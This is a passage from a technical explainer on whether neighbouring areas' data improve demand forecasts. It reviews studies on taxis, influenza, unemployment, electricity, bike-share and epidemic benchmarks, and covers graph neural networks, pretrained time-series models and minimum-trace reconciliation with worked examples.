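| φ | ψ | Extra squared error for one region | Extra squared error for the total |
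|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 6% | 27% |

Separate models lose more accuracy on the total than on single areas because the effects they omit have the same sign. When demand is high across the country, every separate model underestimates how much of it will persist, and these errors add up in the total. With a ψ of 0.1, the loss is small even for the total.

The total can also be easy to forecast directly. If every region has the same overall influence on the others, which Giacomini and Granger call *poolability*, the total follows a simple autoregression, with persistence φ + ψ in the grid example. Few real maps meet the poolability condition exactly.

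### Taxi demand with and without neighbours

A test of the neighbours' contribution has to compare the same model with and without them. Safikhani and colleagues did this for taxi demand. They started with each zip code's own pick-ups in the previous 15 minutes, then added up to five rings of neighbours, with one coefficient per ring in each zip code. They tested on the last third of each record. The table gives mean squared errors for series scaled by their own standard deviations.

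| Rings of neighbours | One day of data | Two days of data | Two days, distant rings penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.222 |
| 4 | – | 0.228 | 0.221 |
| 5 | – | 0.241 | 0.229 |

With one day of data, adding the first ring reduced the squared error by 4 per cent, but adding three rings raised it by 27 per cent. With two days, the first ring reduced it by 10 per cent, and further rings changed it little until the fifth. The extra day of data let the model estimate the additional coefficients with less error.

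Some of the gain may reflect the time of day rather than taxis or passengers moving between areas. The models had no input for the time of day, so rising demand in nearby zip codes may have signalled that rush hour was starting. A stronger baseline would have included the usual weekday pattern, which requires more than two days of data. The test also covers only two ordinary days in October 2015.

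### Influenza in 50 American states

Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, ran a longer comparison. They forecast two weeks ahead the percentage of outpatient visits in each American state that were for influenza-like illness. They fitted the first models to 156 weeks of data from five winters, then refitted them every week through four more winters, which gave 124 test weeks.

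The basic model used a state's three latest weekly figures. Other versions added data from bordering states, the national average or both. They used only whether these added figures had risen, fallen or stayed flat in each of the last two weeks, because reporting differs too much between states for direct comparison. The researchers fitted each version three times, as a linear regression, a median regression and a Poisson regression for counts.

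Adding neighbouring states' data, the national average or both slightly reduced the average error of the linear and median regressions, but did not help the Poisson regressions. Because the neighbours and the national average gave similar gains, Thivierge and colleagues infer that proximity was not the reason for the improvement. They think the extra inputs helped by pulling each state's forecast towards the national trend.

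This comparison somewhat favours the national average. Nebraska borders six states, so the neighbour version added 12 coefficients to its model, while the national average added two. By the earlier break-even rule, with 156 weeks of data, 12 coefficients add roughly 8 per cent to the squared error and two add about 1 per cent. The neighbours' demand could therefore be more informative than the national average and still produce the same net gain. Using a single weighted average of the neighbours' demand would have made the comparison fairer.

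The results also varied widely between states. Nebraska and Idaho both have six neighbours, but the added data consistently made Nebraska's forecasts worse and improved Idaho's in all three types of regression, so the number of coefficients can't fully explain Nebraska's losses. In Hawaii, adding neighbours improved the forecast ranges but made the single-figure forecasts less accurate. Its "neighbours" were California, Oregon and Washington, thousands of kilometres away. The researchers found no regional pattern in which states benefited. The gains also varied over time. In the winter of 2016–17, they were large at the peak of the season but turned into losses just after it.

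A single model for all 50 states was the least accurate version, and the only one that did worse than repeating the latest figure. It used full pooling, with the same constant term for every state, so its result is weak evidence about models that share slopes but give each state its own level.

All the models used the final, revised figures, which forecasters would not have had at the time. A weak effect between states also does not rule out a stronger one between cities. Thivierge and colleagues note that the main population centres of two bordering states may be far apart, and that earlier research found spatial patterns in how influenza spreads between cities.

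### Tourism studies with weaker baselines

Two tourism studies report clearer gains, but their comparisons don't isolate the neighbours' contribution. In *Forecasting international tourism demand*, Jiao, Li and Chen (2020) forecast arrivals in 37 European countries one to three periods ahead. Both of their spatial models beat an autoregressive moving-average model, exponential smoothing and a naive forecast at every horizon. The more accurate one was a "local" model that allowed for differences between countries. The researchers' university, the University of Surrey, reports in a summary, *Improving Tourism Demand Forecasting Accuracy* (2021), that the local model's advantage was up to 26 per cent overall.

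That figure is a maximum and may come from the comparison with the weakest of the three baselines. None of the baselines was the same model without the neighbours' data, so the advantage could also come from differences in the models' form or in how their coefficients were estimated.

Yang and Zhang's study of 29 Chinese provincial regions gives some indication of where neighbours' data help, although its spatial models also shared coefficients. Across one- and two-period forecasts, the spatial models did better relative to the other models in regions whose tourism was more closely associated with that of nearby regions. A planner might therefore expect larger gains for a cluster of similar resorts than for an isolated resort.

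### Unemployment in 176 German districts

Forecasting unemployment by district raises problems similar to those of forecasting demand by area. Schanne and colleagues had monthly records from 1998 for 176 German labour-agency districts, and forecast each month of 2004, 2005 and 2006 from the December before that year. The table gives average absolute errors as percentages of unemployment.

| Model | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
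|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing with season | 6.1 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| ARIMA | 4.3 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| Trend, season and business cycle | 4.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| The same plus own past | 4.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| The same plus bordering districts' past | 4.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| The same plus nearby districts' past | 4.1 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

The models in the last three rows each add one kind of past unemployment to the model in the third row. Adding bordering districts reduced the error by 11 per cent in 2004 and 1 per cent in 2005, but raised it by 2 per cent in 2006. In significance tests for individual districts, the model with bordering districts was better than the basic model in 72 districts and worse in 47 in 2004. In 2006 it was better in 60 and worse in 63.

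A change in how Germany counted the unemployed disrupted the data in January 2005, so the later years are a harsh test. But 2004 provides only one forecast origin. The researchers never combined a district's own past with its neighbours' past, because estimating both with many lags was too difficult computationally, so the results don't show whether adding neighbours' data improves on a good model of a district's own history.

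The study shows that even a strong spatial pattern may improve forecasts only a little. The researchers measured the pattern with Moran's index, which is near zero when neighbouring areas are unrelated and approaches one when they are very similar. It was 0.79 for unemployment rates and 0.47 for their growth. Neighbouring districts were clearly alike, but each district's own level and seasonal pattern already captured much of what they had in common.

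The later *Forecasting regional labour markets with GVAR models and indicators* (Schanne, 2010) found that accounting for spatial dependence can improve on a simple two-variable model. This is again an easier test than beating the best model for each district.

### Electricity prices in 39 European zones

Chomon and Ziel forecast the next day's hourly electricity prices in 39 European price zones. Prices resemble demand even less than unemployment does, but the baseline was strong. Each zone had its own model for each hour, which used past prices, the day of the week, the season, fuel prices and the forecast of the zone's own *residual load* (electricity demand minus wind and solar output). The network version added other zones' residual loads. The researchers updated the models daily from October 2020 and tested the final forecasts from October 2023 to September 2025.

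The network version reduced the root mean squared error by 7.2 or 7.3 per cent on average, depending on the estimation method. A step that corrects for recent errors accounted for 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of this reduction. When both versions included that step, the network version's average error was 5.6 per cent lower. The table compares the two versions for some of the zones, in euros per megawatt-hour.

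| Zone | Own data only | With other zones | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 19.1 | 16.0 | −16% |
| Netherlands | 26.8 | 23.2 | −14% |
| Western Denmark | 28.4 | 24.6 | −14% |
| Spain | 16.7 | 16.2 | −3% |
| Germany and Luxembourg | 24.0 | 23.2 | −3% |
| Finland | 51.5 | 51.1 | −1% |
| Northern Italy | 13.3 | 13.3 | none |

Most zones did best with data from markets within two to four links, and data from more distant markets added little. The reported results use the best radius for each zone, which the researchers appear to have chosen using the test period. A planner would have to choose the radius in advance, so would probably gain somewhat less.

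The added inputs were also mainly forecasts of the neighbours' conditions on the day being forecast, not the neighbours' recent prices, so they resemble a weather forecast more than a spatial lag. A supplier can likewise use what it knows about the week ahead in a neighbouring district. For example, if a branch will be closed for repairs, the model for the branch next door can include the closure before any customers have moved.

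### What separates the large gains from the small ones

The most plausible reason for the large gains in electricity is that power flows between zones through cables. A single auction calculation also sets prices across the connected markets. Portugal gained far more than Spain, whose much larger market affects Portugal more than Portugal affects it. A small district next to a city with many pharmacies would probably also gain more than the city, because the city's shortages could send it many customers and its own shortages would hardly affect the city.

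Neighbours' latest demand helps less at longer horizons because a neighbour's surge fades like any other deviation. In the invented variant with φ and ψ both at 0.4, adding it to the district's own latest demand reduces the squared error by 5 per cent at one week, 4 per cent at two weeks and 1 per cent at four. The taxi forecasts were for 15 minutes ahead, while the German forecasts extended up to 12 months, by which time the neighbours' latest figures would have lost most of their predictive value. Advance information, such as the electricity forecasts or a planned closure, doesn't fade in this way.

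Chomon and Ziel could estimate separate coefficients for many neighbours because they had at least five years of daily data before the test began. A supplier with 104 weeks of data would do better to start with one spatial lag and a shared ψ.

Noise in the neighbours' figures makes them less useful and can change which areas are worth including. In the influenza data, the number of clinics reporting varies from week to week, so a rise in one neighbouring state may come from a change in reporting. Much of that noise cancels in the national average, which could therefore forecast as well as the neighbours' figures even if the illness does spread across state borders. For small districts with few sales, a regional average may likewise work better than the two or three nearest districts. A comparison with placebo neighbours can show whether proximity improves the forecast.

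## Neural networks that read many areas at once

A spatial lag gives each neighbour a fixed weight and assumes that a surge next door always has the same proportional effect. A neural network can instead learn which areas matter, and it can learn to respond to a neighbour's surge only when, for example, the area's own demand hasn't risen yet. But it has many more coefficients to estimate, and in the most careful comparisons the extra flexibility has brought small gains or none.

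### One step of a graph neural network

A *graph* is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. In demand forecasting, each node is usually an area, and the strength of each link comes from a weight matrix like the one used for a spatial lag. A *graph neural network* stores a short list of numbers for each area, its *state*, which at first contains the area's recent demand. In one step, the network collects the states of an area's neighbours, takes their weighted average, combines it with the area's own state and uses the result to update that state:

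new state = f(A × own state + B × weighted average of neighbours' states + constant)

A and B are tables of coefficients that the network learns from data. The function f is nonlinear, and a common choice sets negative numbers to zero. *Probabilistic Demand Forecasting with Graph Neural Networks* (Kozodoi, Zinovyeva and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version with equal weights for all neighbours and one table of coefficients.

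In the invented example used to explain the spatial lag, one district's demand was 20 packs above usual. Its four neighbours averaged 15 packs above usual with equal weights and 30 with weights based on customer trips. Suppose the network has learned to calculate two numbers for each district:

first number = max(0, 0.4 × own demand + 0.4 × neighbours' average)

second number = max(0, neighbours' average − own demand)

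and to forecast the first number plus 0.3 times the second.

| | Equal weights | Weights by customer trips |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' average | 15 | 30 |
| First number | 14 | 20 |
| Second number | 0 | 10 |
| Forecast | 14 | 23 |

The first number is the forecast from the space-time autoregression. The second is positive only when demand is further above its usual level next door than in the district itself, so it can represent a surge that has not arrived yet. A linear model can't make this distinction.

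Repeating the step brings in information from farther away, because the neighbours' states already reflect demand in their own neighbours. On a square grid where each district has four neighbours, a district's state depends on 5 districts after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. But each step also averages a district's state with its neighbours' states, so after many steps the states of nearby districts become hard to tell apart.

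All areas share the same coefficients, so one step with 16 numbers in each state has 528 coefficients whether the supplier serves 300 districts or 3,000. For 300 districts, a full vector autoregression has 90,000 coefficients, and a space-time autoregression with shared coefficients has two.

The graph step combines data across areas, and another part of the network has to combine data across weeks. That part can be a recurrent network or a *temporal convolution*, which applies the same small set of coefficients to every run of, say, three successive weeks.

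### Learned graphs and attention

Links between areas can reflect more than their positions on a map. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes ride-hailing models that use several graphs at once, based on shared borders, similar activities and transport connections, so data from two distant business districts can help forecast each other's demand. In *Learning to Transfer Across Modes* (Zhao and Luo, 2026), the links between bicycle or metro stations combine distance with recent trips. Older trips count for less, so the graph changes as travel patterns change.

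A network can also learn the graph from the demand data. Ye (2026), in *STAGformer*, a model of bicycle demand in New York and Chicago, describes one way to do this. Each station i has a list of learned numbers, eᵢ, and a pair of stations gets a high score if their lists are similar:

score = max(0, eᵢ · eⱼ) / τ

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each of a station's scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. The learned constant τ determines how unequal the weights are. Suppose that, in the invented example with 300 districts, one of the other 299 has a dot product of 2 and the rest have zero. If τ is 1, the related district gets only 2.4 per cent of the weight, because the 298 unrelated districts share the remainder. If τ is 0.25, it gets 91 per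 cent.

With ten numbers per district, this graph needs 3,000 learned values instead of a separate weight for each of the 89,700 ordered pairs of districts. But the weights stay the same from week to week.

*Attention* recalculates the weights from the latest data. The network derives three lists of numbers from each area's current state: a query, a key and a value. It scores one area's query against every area's key, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. One district can therefore have a large weight in another's forecast in weeks when its own demand has just jumped, and a small weight in other weeks.

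Comparing every district with every district takes 90,000 scores a week for 300 districts. Ye reduces this with a few *agents*, extra states that first collect information from all stations and then pass it back to each one. With ten agents, 300 districts need 6,000 scores. An agent resembles the common factor in a factor model, since both summarise all the areas, but the weights used to form an agent can change every week.

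### One shared network that reads each series separately

The alternative design applies the same network to every area but forecasts each area from only that area's history. This is a global model in the sense used earlier. Neural network researchers call it *channel-independent*, because they call each series a "channel".

In 2023, several networks that ignored the other areas' latest demand were at least as accurate as more elaborate ones that combined the series. Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) attributed this to a trade-off between capacity and robustness. A network that reads all the series can represent more relationships, but its forecasts worsen more when patterns in the data change, for example after a new bridge changes where people shop. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites this trade-off as a reason why related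 series don't always help.

The amount of data matters too. With 12-week windows, a network that reads one district at a time has 27,600 training examples from the invented supplier, each with 12 demand figures. A network that reads all 300 districts together has only 92 examples, one per week, each with 3,600 figures. A graph network is between these extremes because it shares coefficients across districts and reads mainly each district's neighbours.

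Which design is better depends on the data. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the network TSMixer, in which combining information across series helped more on the M5 retail data than on common long-horizon benchmarks, where the gains were limited. The gain was also small in the traffic-sensor study, where a cautious correction based on other series reduced errors by only 0.4 per cent on average.

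### Demand forecasts with and without a graph

In 2023, Kozodoi and colleagues compared DeepAR, Amazon's recurrent network, with and without an added graph network. Both versions used the same data and the same settings for the recurrent part. The graph's nodes were products instead of areas, and its links connected products with similar attributes.

Adding the graph reduced the root mean squared error by 4 per cent for 629 products of one retailer and by 32 per cent for 8,810 products of another. The mean absolute error fell less, by 2 and 9 per cent respectively, so avoiding a few very large errors accounted for much of the second retailer's gain. Training took about two and a half times as long.

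The second retailer's results also suggest that neighbours' sales were not the main reason for the gain. About 42 per cent of its products had no neighbours in the graph, so neighbours' recent sales can't have improved their forecasts. But the root mean squared error fell by 32 per cent both for products with neighbours and for all products together, so it must have fallen by about as much for products without neighbours. The graph network also added layers and changed how the researchers grouped the training data, and either could explain the improvement. Mean absolute error did fall more for products with neighbours, by about 11 per cent compared with roughly 5 per cent for the others.

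Another difficulty is that graph models often include a label identifying each area. Ye's network, for example, learns a separate list of numbers for each station and adds it to the station's inputs. A version without the graph should keep these labels, because otherwise the measured benefit of the graph will include the benefit of the labels.

The value of spatial links may also depend on the service. *ADFormer* (2025) reports that in tests on New York data, links between areas were essential for forecasting taxi demand, while patterns over time mattered most for bicycle demand. The suggested reason is that taxi trips are longer and connect areas with different functions.

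In the most careful recent comparison, *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) forecast bicycle trips one hour ahead around 342 metro stations in Shanghai. They used 20 days of data from December 2022 and tested each network on three two-day periods. They trained every network three times per period, with and without data on metro passengers. The table shows the mean absolute error in departures per station per hour.

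| Network | How it combines stations | Bicycle data only | With metro data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | reads all stations in one long input | 1.001 | 0.988 |
| ST-GCN | graph of nearby stations | 1.031 | 1.007 |
| MBC-GCN | graph of nearby stations, learned calendar inputs | 1.051 | 1.019 |

The network without a graph had the lowest error in both columns. The graph therefore brought no visible benefit, but the results don't show that it is harmful, because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs and the ranking changed from one test period to another. The LSTM also reads all the stations, so the test doesn't show whether other stations' data were useful.

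A much simpler method was just as accurate. It averages a station's demand at each hour of the day over recent days, pulls this daily pattern towards the one shared by all stations, and scales the result to match recent demand. The pull is stronger for quiet stations. With the equivalent of three days of data, the method gives a station's own pattern 86 per cent of the weight if the station has 20 trips an hour, and 6 per cent if it has one trip every five hours. The method is a partial pooling of the daily pattern and uses neither neighbours' recent demand nor metro data.

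On the 309 stations with enough trips to evaluate, the simple method's error was 1.068, compared with 1.072 for the LSTM with metro data. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error to 1.036 and improved accuracy at 87 per cent of stations. When Pang and colleagues trained a network to correct the simple forecasts, it typically changed them by only about 4 per cent and hardly improved them.

The LSTM's forecasts added up to 76 per cent of actual demand at these stations. In the full data, 41 per cent of hourly station records had no departures, so forecasting too low can reduce the mean absolute error. An operator who used these forecasts to decide how many bicycles to provide would run short.

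Members of the same team had earlier reported that a graph network's percentage errors were 22 to 36 per cent lower than an LSTM's on the Shanghai data, but only the graph network had metro data. When Pang and colleagues rebuilt the test, the simple method's error was 16 to 41 per cent lower than the graph network's published error.

Twenty days is very little data for training a network, and bicycle use fell sharply over that period because of a wave of COVID-19. The simple method's scaling step is especially well suited to such a decline. The networks might compare more favourably on a longer, steadier record.

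### SpatialEpiBench: spatial models on epidemic data

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) provides a broader comparison in epidemic forecasting, where cases can spread from one area to the next. It compares 11 spatial methods with three that forecast each series from its own history. Eight of the spatial methods are general networks, many of them designed for road traffic, and the other three were designed for epidemics. The single-series methods are a simple linear network called DLinear, a separate autoregression for each area, and a forecast that repeats the last value.

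The 11 main data sets cover areas, mostly states or provinces, in the United States, Canada and Australia. Nine are daily and two are weekly. They include COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions, doctor visits, influenza-like illness and deaths from respiratory disease. The graph linked areas that were geographic neighbours.

The researchers used a rolling-origin test. They trained each fitted model on the most recent 100 observations, keeping the last 20 of these to choose between versions. Each model took the latest 12 observations as input and forecast from the next eight origins before they retrained it from scratch. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead with weekly data and one to 28 days ahead with daily data.

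Every method beat the baseline of repeating the last value in fewer than half of the forecasts. Almost all also had a higher root mean squared error than this baseline, and the spatial methods were not consistently better than the single-series ones. For influenza-like illness, all the methods did worse than the baseline at one week ahead, but some did slightly better at four weeks.

During outbreaks, nearly all methods did worse than repeating the last value, even though that value soon becomes too low and neighbours' data should therefore be most useful. The errors of spatial methods were up to 12 per cent higher than those from repeating the last value. These methods strongly underpredicted the rise and sometimes detected an outbreak only near its end.

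Lyu and colleagues then tried to improve the networks by adding calendar inputs, excluding zeros and outliers from training, or adding equations for how infections spread. Choosing the best combination for each method and data set reduced errors by an average of 9 per cent. This figure is optimistic because a forecaster wouldn't know that combination in advance. Many methods were still less accurate than repeating the last value, and the spatial ones gained no consistent advantage.

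The table shows root mean squared errors from further tests. The figures are comparable only within a row. The first two rows are for forecasts seven days ahead.

| Data | Repeat last value | Other single-series method | Best method using the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, US states | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.859 |
| COVID-19 cases, 295 US hospital regions | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| COVID-19 cases, 20 Italian regions | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.919 |
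| Hospital admissions for RSV, a respiratory virus | 0.988 | 0.895 | 0.753 |

States may be too large for their borders to show how a disease spreads, but the graph didn't help with 295 smaller hospital regions either. In the last row, the best method with a graph beat both single-series methods, but a version of another network without a graph, described next, had an even lower error of 0.687.

That network came from an automated search. The researchers started with a simple graph network and ran TusoAI, a program that uses a language model to rewrite forecasting code and keeps the changes that reduce the error. They instructed it to use the graph, and over 24 hours it tried more than 250 ways of representing adjacency, including averages over several rings of neighbours. The search used only the influenza data, but the resulting network beat a forecast that repeats the last value on 6 of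 the 11 data sets.

When Lyu and colleagues removed every spatial part of this network, it kept much of the improvement, and on many data sets it did better. The remaining network still shared its coefficients across areas. Much of the gain therefore came from better use of each area's own history, and possibly from sharing coefficients. Similarly, in the influenza regressions, neighbours helped no more than the national average. The search had a budget of only 20 dollars, so a longer search might still find a useful spatial representation.

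The short training history probably put the larger networks at a disadvantage, but doubling it to 200 observations on five data sets didn't change which method was best on any of them. The best method on one of the five, the influenza data, was a spatial network with an error of about 0.82. In a separate check, repeating the figure from the same week last year also gave an error of 0.82, while repeating the latest figure gave 1.08, so the spatial network may have been no better than a seasonal baseline.

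The result is more relevant to the invented supplier because its 104 weeks of data are close to the benchmark's 100 observations, but other features make it less relevant. Disease reports contain revisions and delays that sales records may not have, and the benchmark used final figures that forecasters wouldn't have had at the time. Several of the daily series were also smoothed, which makes it hard to beat a forecast that repeats the last value a day or two ahead. The researchers tested geographic neighbours but not travel flows. They also scored only single-figure forecasts, so a spatial model could still have given better estimates of the range of possible outcomes.

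### Pretrained models that accept several series

A planner can avoid training a network by using a *time series foundation model*, which its developers have already trained on a very large collection of series. The planner supplies a recent history and gets a forecast. Early foundation models mostly forecast one series at a time. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in 2025, also accepts several related series, and a planner can mark some of them as inputs whose future values are known, such as planned prices.

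Chronos-2 cuts each series' history into short stretches called patches. It alternates between attention across the patches of a single series and attention across related series at the same point in time. It therefore needs both kinds to connect demand in one area to demand in another much later. Its developers trained it on real and artificial individual series, but they created the links between series artificially, so the model has not learned from real examples of demand moving between areas.

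Other developers have since released similar models. Google's TimesFM-3 (August 2026) also alternates attention over time and across series. TiRex-2 combines a recurrent network with attention across series. The other two models that Choi and colleagues tested are t0 and the much smaller CITRAS-FM.

Good average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that such a model makes good use of related series. Choi and colleagues therefore generated data with known links, so they could calculate how much each related series should improve the forecast. They compared the five pretrained models with simpler ones fitted only to the history in each test case. In most cases, the models used 512 time steps of history to forecast the next eight.

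In the easiest test, the target was an exact copy of another series from 8 or 16 steps earlier, so the other series' history contained the values to be forecast. With only the target's history, the five models had a mean absolute error of about 0.80. A sparse linear regression, similar to the lasso, found the link and reduced the error to 0.001. Adding the other series' history greatly reduced Chronos-2's error but left the other four models' errors close to 0.80. When noise made up 36 per cent of the target's variance, Chronos-2's error with the 8-step delay was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the regression.

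### Shared signals and irrelevant series

In a second test, the target and the related series all reflected the same slowly changing hidden factor, each with its own noise. The factor resembles the invented wave of illness that affects demand in every district. The table shows how each model's error changed when Choi and colleagues added other series to the target's own history.

| Model | One related series | 16 related series | One related and 15 irrelevant series |
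|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | −2.0% | −5.1% | −2.0% |
| Fitted factor model | −2.4% | −5.2% | −2.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | −1.6% | −4.2% | −1.6% |
| t0 | −2.0% | −3.0% | −1.4% |
| Chronos-2 | −2.1% | −2.9% | −0.8% |
| TiRex-2 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −0.1% |
| CITRAS-FM | −0.3% | −0.9% | −0.2% |

The largest possible gain was only about 5 per cent because most of the target's variation was unpredictable. TimesFM-3 achieved most of that gain and was the best at combining many noisy signals, although another model handled delayed copies better. Irrelevant series hardly affected TimesFM-3, but they removed most of Chronos-2's gain and nearly all of TiRex-2's. Chronos-2 was also less accurate with 16 related series than with four, even though the additional series contained useful information.

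The fitted factor model was more accurate than every pretrained model in all of these settings, but it had the advantage that its form matched the process that generated the data, so it only had to estimate the coefficients. The sparse regression, which made fewer assumptions, lost more accuracy from the 15 irrelevant series than any pretrained model did. With 104 observations instead of 512, both fitted models would be less precise, so a pretrained model might compare better on the supplier's data.

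A third test is closer to a spillover. A brief event in one series caused a rise, a fall or both in the target after a fixed delay, and the history contained nine examples. Choi and colleagues then added another event and measured how much of the correct response appeared in the forecast. A regression designed to find such responses reproduced 67 to 78 per cent of it on average, whatever the delay. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 responded clearly when the event and the response happened together and the models were given the event in advance. Both responded only weakly when the event was further back in the observed history, as a neighbour's surge several weeks ago would be. The other three models hardly responded at any delay.

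A pretrained model that accepts the neighbours' series won't necessarily detect a spillover. A planner who suspects a particular delay can easily check for it with a regression that includes that lag. A planner who uses Chronos-2 or TiRex-2 would also do better to supply a few carefully chosen neighbours than all 299 other districts.

### Using forecasts of other series as inputs

Pretrained models can also use future values of related series, but in practice those values are often forecasts themselves. Choi and colleagues tested what happens when such values suddenly become unreliable. Chronos-2 had an error of 0.80 without the related series and 0.59 with its correct future values. When the related series had been accurate in the past but its supplied future values were unrelated to the target, the error rose to 1.26. When the series had been equally unreliable in the past, the error was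 0.80 again, so the model gave it little influence. A vector autoregression failed similarly, with an error of 1.21 after the sudden change.

The last tests used three real data sets, which paired temperature with electricity use, wind speed with power output, and customer numbers with shop sales. Each model first forecast both series together. Choi and colleagues then gave it the median forecast of the related series as if it were a known future value, and had it forecast the target again. This made the predicted ranges worse for every model on all three data sets. For example, Chronos-2's 80 per cent range for shop sales contained the actual figure 76.5 per cent of the time in the first forecast, but only 37.4 per cent in the second.

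The second forecast treated an uncertain number as certain, so its ranges were too narrow. Repeating it with 100 possible futures for the related series and combining the results raised the figure to 73.9 per cent. The invented supplier faces the same problem when it forecasts two weeks ahead and needs next week's demand in neighbouring districts as an input. If it used a single forecast for each neighbour, its range would be too narrow and it would hold too little reserve stock.

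## Making area forecasts agree with regional totals

An organisation that forecasts at several levels usually finds that its lower-level forecasts don't sum to its higher-level ones. Suppose the invented supplier's 300 district forecasts sum to 10,200 packs for next week, while a separate model of national demand predicts 9,600. The depots and the central buyers would then prepare for different amounts of demand. Reconciliation makes the forecasts agree. It can also make a district's forecast more accurate, because the national record includes demand from every other district.

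### Bottom-up and top-down forecasts

A *bottom-up* forecast of the total adds up the area forecasts without changing them, so it can't improve them. A *top-down* forecast predicts the total and divides it among the areas, usually by their past shares of demand. The total is often easier to forecast because chance variation in different areas partly cancels, but fixed shares don't reflect changes that affect only one area.

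Top-down forecasts therefore work best when all areas follow the same pattern. In a simulation based on ambulance calls in Alberta, Canada, *Forecasting to support EMS tactical planning* (Rezaei and Ingólfsson, 2024) found that bottom-up approaches did better than top-down ones when regions had extremely different weekly patterns. Top-down forecasts can be unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, although many papers state that they are always biased. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two areas respond identically to the same hidden factor, so half of an unbiased total forecast is an unbiased forecast for each area.

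Both approaches start from forecasts at a single level. In *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011) instead proposed forecasting every series at every level independently and then combining all the forecasts.

### The minimum-trace formula

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, derived the version that has become standard, *minimum-trace reconciliation* or MinT. It starts from the *summing matrix* S, which records how the areas add up. For an invented region made up of two districts, North and South, S has three rows and two columns:

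| Series | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying S by the two district figures gives the total and both districts. The forecasts before any adjustment are the *base forecasts*, and the formula is

reconciled forecasts = S × (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ × SᵀW⁻¹ × base forecasts

Here Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and W is the *covariance matrix* of the base forecasts' errors. Its diagonal holds each series' error variance, and its other entries measure how the errors of different series move together. The superscript −1 means a matrix inverse.

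Suppose the base forecasts are 40 packs for North, 62 for South and 96 for the total, with error variances of 16, 25 and 20 and no correlation between the errors. W⁻¹ then weights each forecast by one over its variance, so accurate forecasts count for more. The weights are 0.0625 for North, 0.04 for South and 0.05 for the total. For each district, SᵀW⁻¹ adds up the weighted forecasts of all the series that include it. This gives 0.0625 × 40 + 0.05 × 96 = 7.30 for North and 0.04 × 62 + 0.05 × 96 = 7.28 for South. The term SᵀW⁻¹S supplies the coefficients of two equations for the reconciled forecasts:

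0.1125 × North + 0.05 × South = 7.30

0.05 × North + 0.09 × South = 7.28

Inverting SᵀW⁻¹S solves them, and the first S in the formula adds the two solutions to get the total.

When the errors are uncorrelated, the adjustments are simpler to calculate. The district forecasts add up to 102, which is 6 more than the total forecast, and each series is adjusted by a share of that gap proportional to its error variance. The variances sum to 61, so North's share is 16/61.

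| Series | Base forecast | Error variance | Adjustment | Reconciled forecast | New error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 16 | −1.6 | 38.4 | 11.8 |
| South | 62 | 25 | −2.5 | 59.5 | 14.8 |
| Total | 96 | 20 | +2.0 | 98.0 | 13.4 |

The reconciled districts add up to the total apart from rounding. South changes most because its forecast was the least reliable.

The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the trace of the errors' covariance matrix is the sum of the error variances. If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is correct, no other linear method that keeps the forecasts unbiased and makes them add up gives a smaller sum. Under these conditions, as *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) notes, the reconciled forecasts are at least as accurate as the base forecasts in terms of expected squared error. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*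 (Neubauer and Filzmoser, 2024) points out that reconciliation can still make the forecast for a particular period worse.

The example makes the gains look larger than they usually are. An unexpected surge in North raises both North's demand and the total, so the errors of the two forecasts are normally correlated. Suppose that unpredictable changes in demand account for 12 of North's error variance of 16 and 20 of South's 25, and that faults in the district models account for the remaining 4 and 5. If faults in the total model add 3, the total's error variance is 12 + 20 + 3 = 35.

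When the planner compares the forecasts, the surprises haven't happened yet, so the gap reflects only the models' faults. North should absorb 4/12 of the gap, South 5/12 and the total 3/12, which gives forecasts of 38.0 for North, 59.5 for South and 97.5 for the total. These forecasts are close to those in the table, but North's error variance falls by only 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when the errors were uncorrelated.

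### How a total improves an area forecast without any spillover

A model of the total can capture something that the area models miss. For example, a national model can estimate a holiday effect more precisely or use an input that is available only nationally. If the district forecasts add up to less than the national forecast, they are probably too low on average, and the planner can raise them even if demand in one district doesn't affect demand in another.

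In the invented wave of illness, a district's separate model has a mean squared error of 1.60 times the local variance, and the lowest possible error using all 300 records is 1.36. Reconciling the district forecasts with a forecast of the national total reduces the error to 1.48, which is half of the possible improvement. This corrects the error that all the district models share because they respond too slowly when the wave changes. Each district's forecast still contains an error due to its own latest chance variation.

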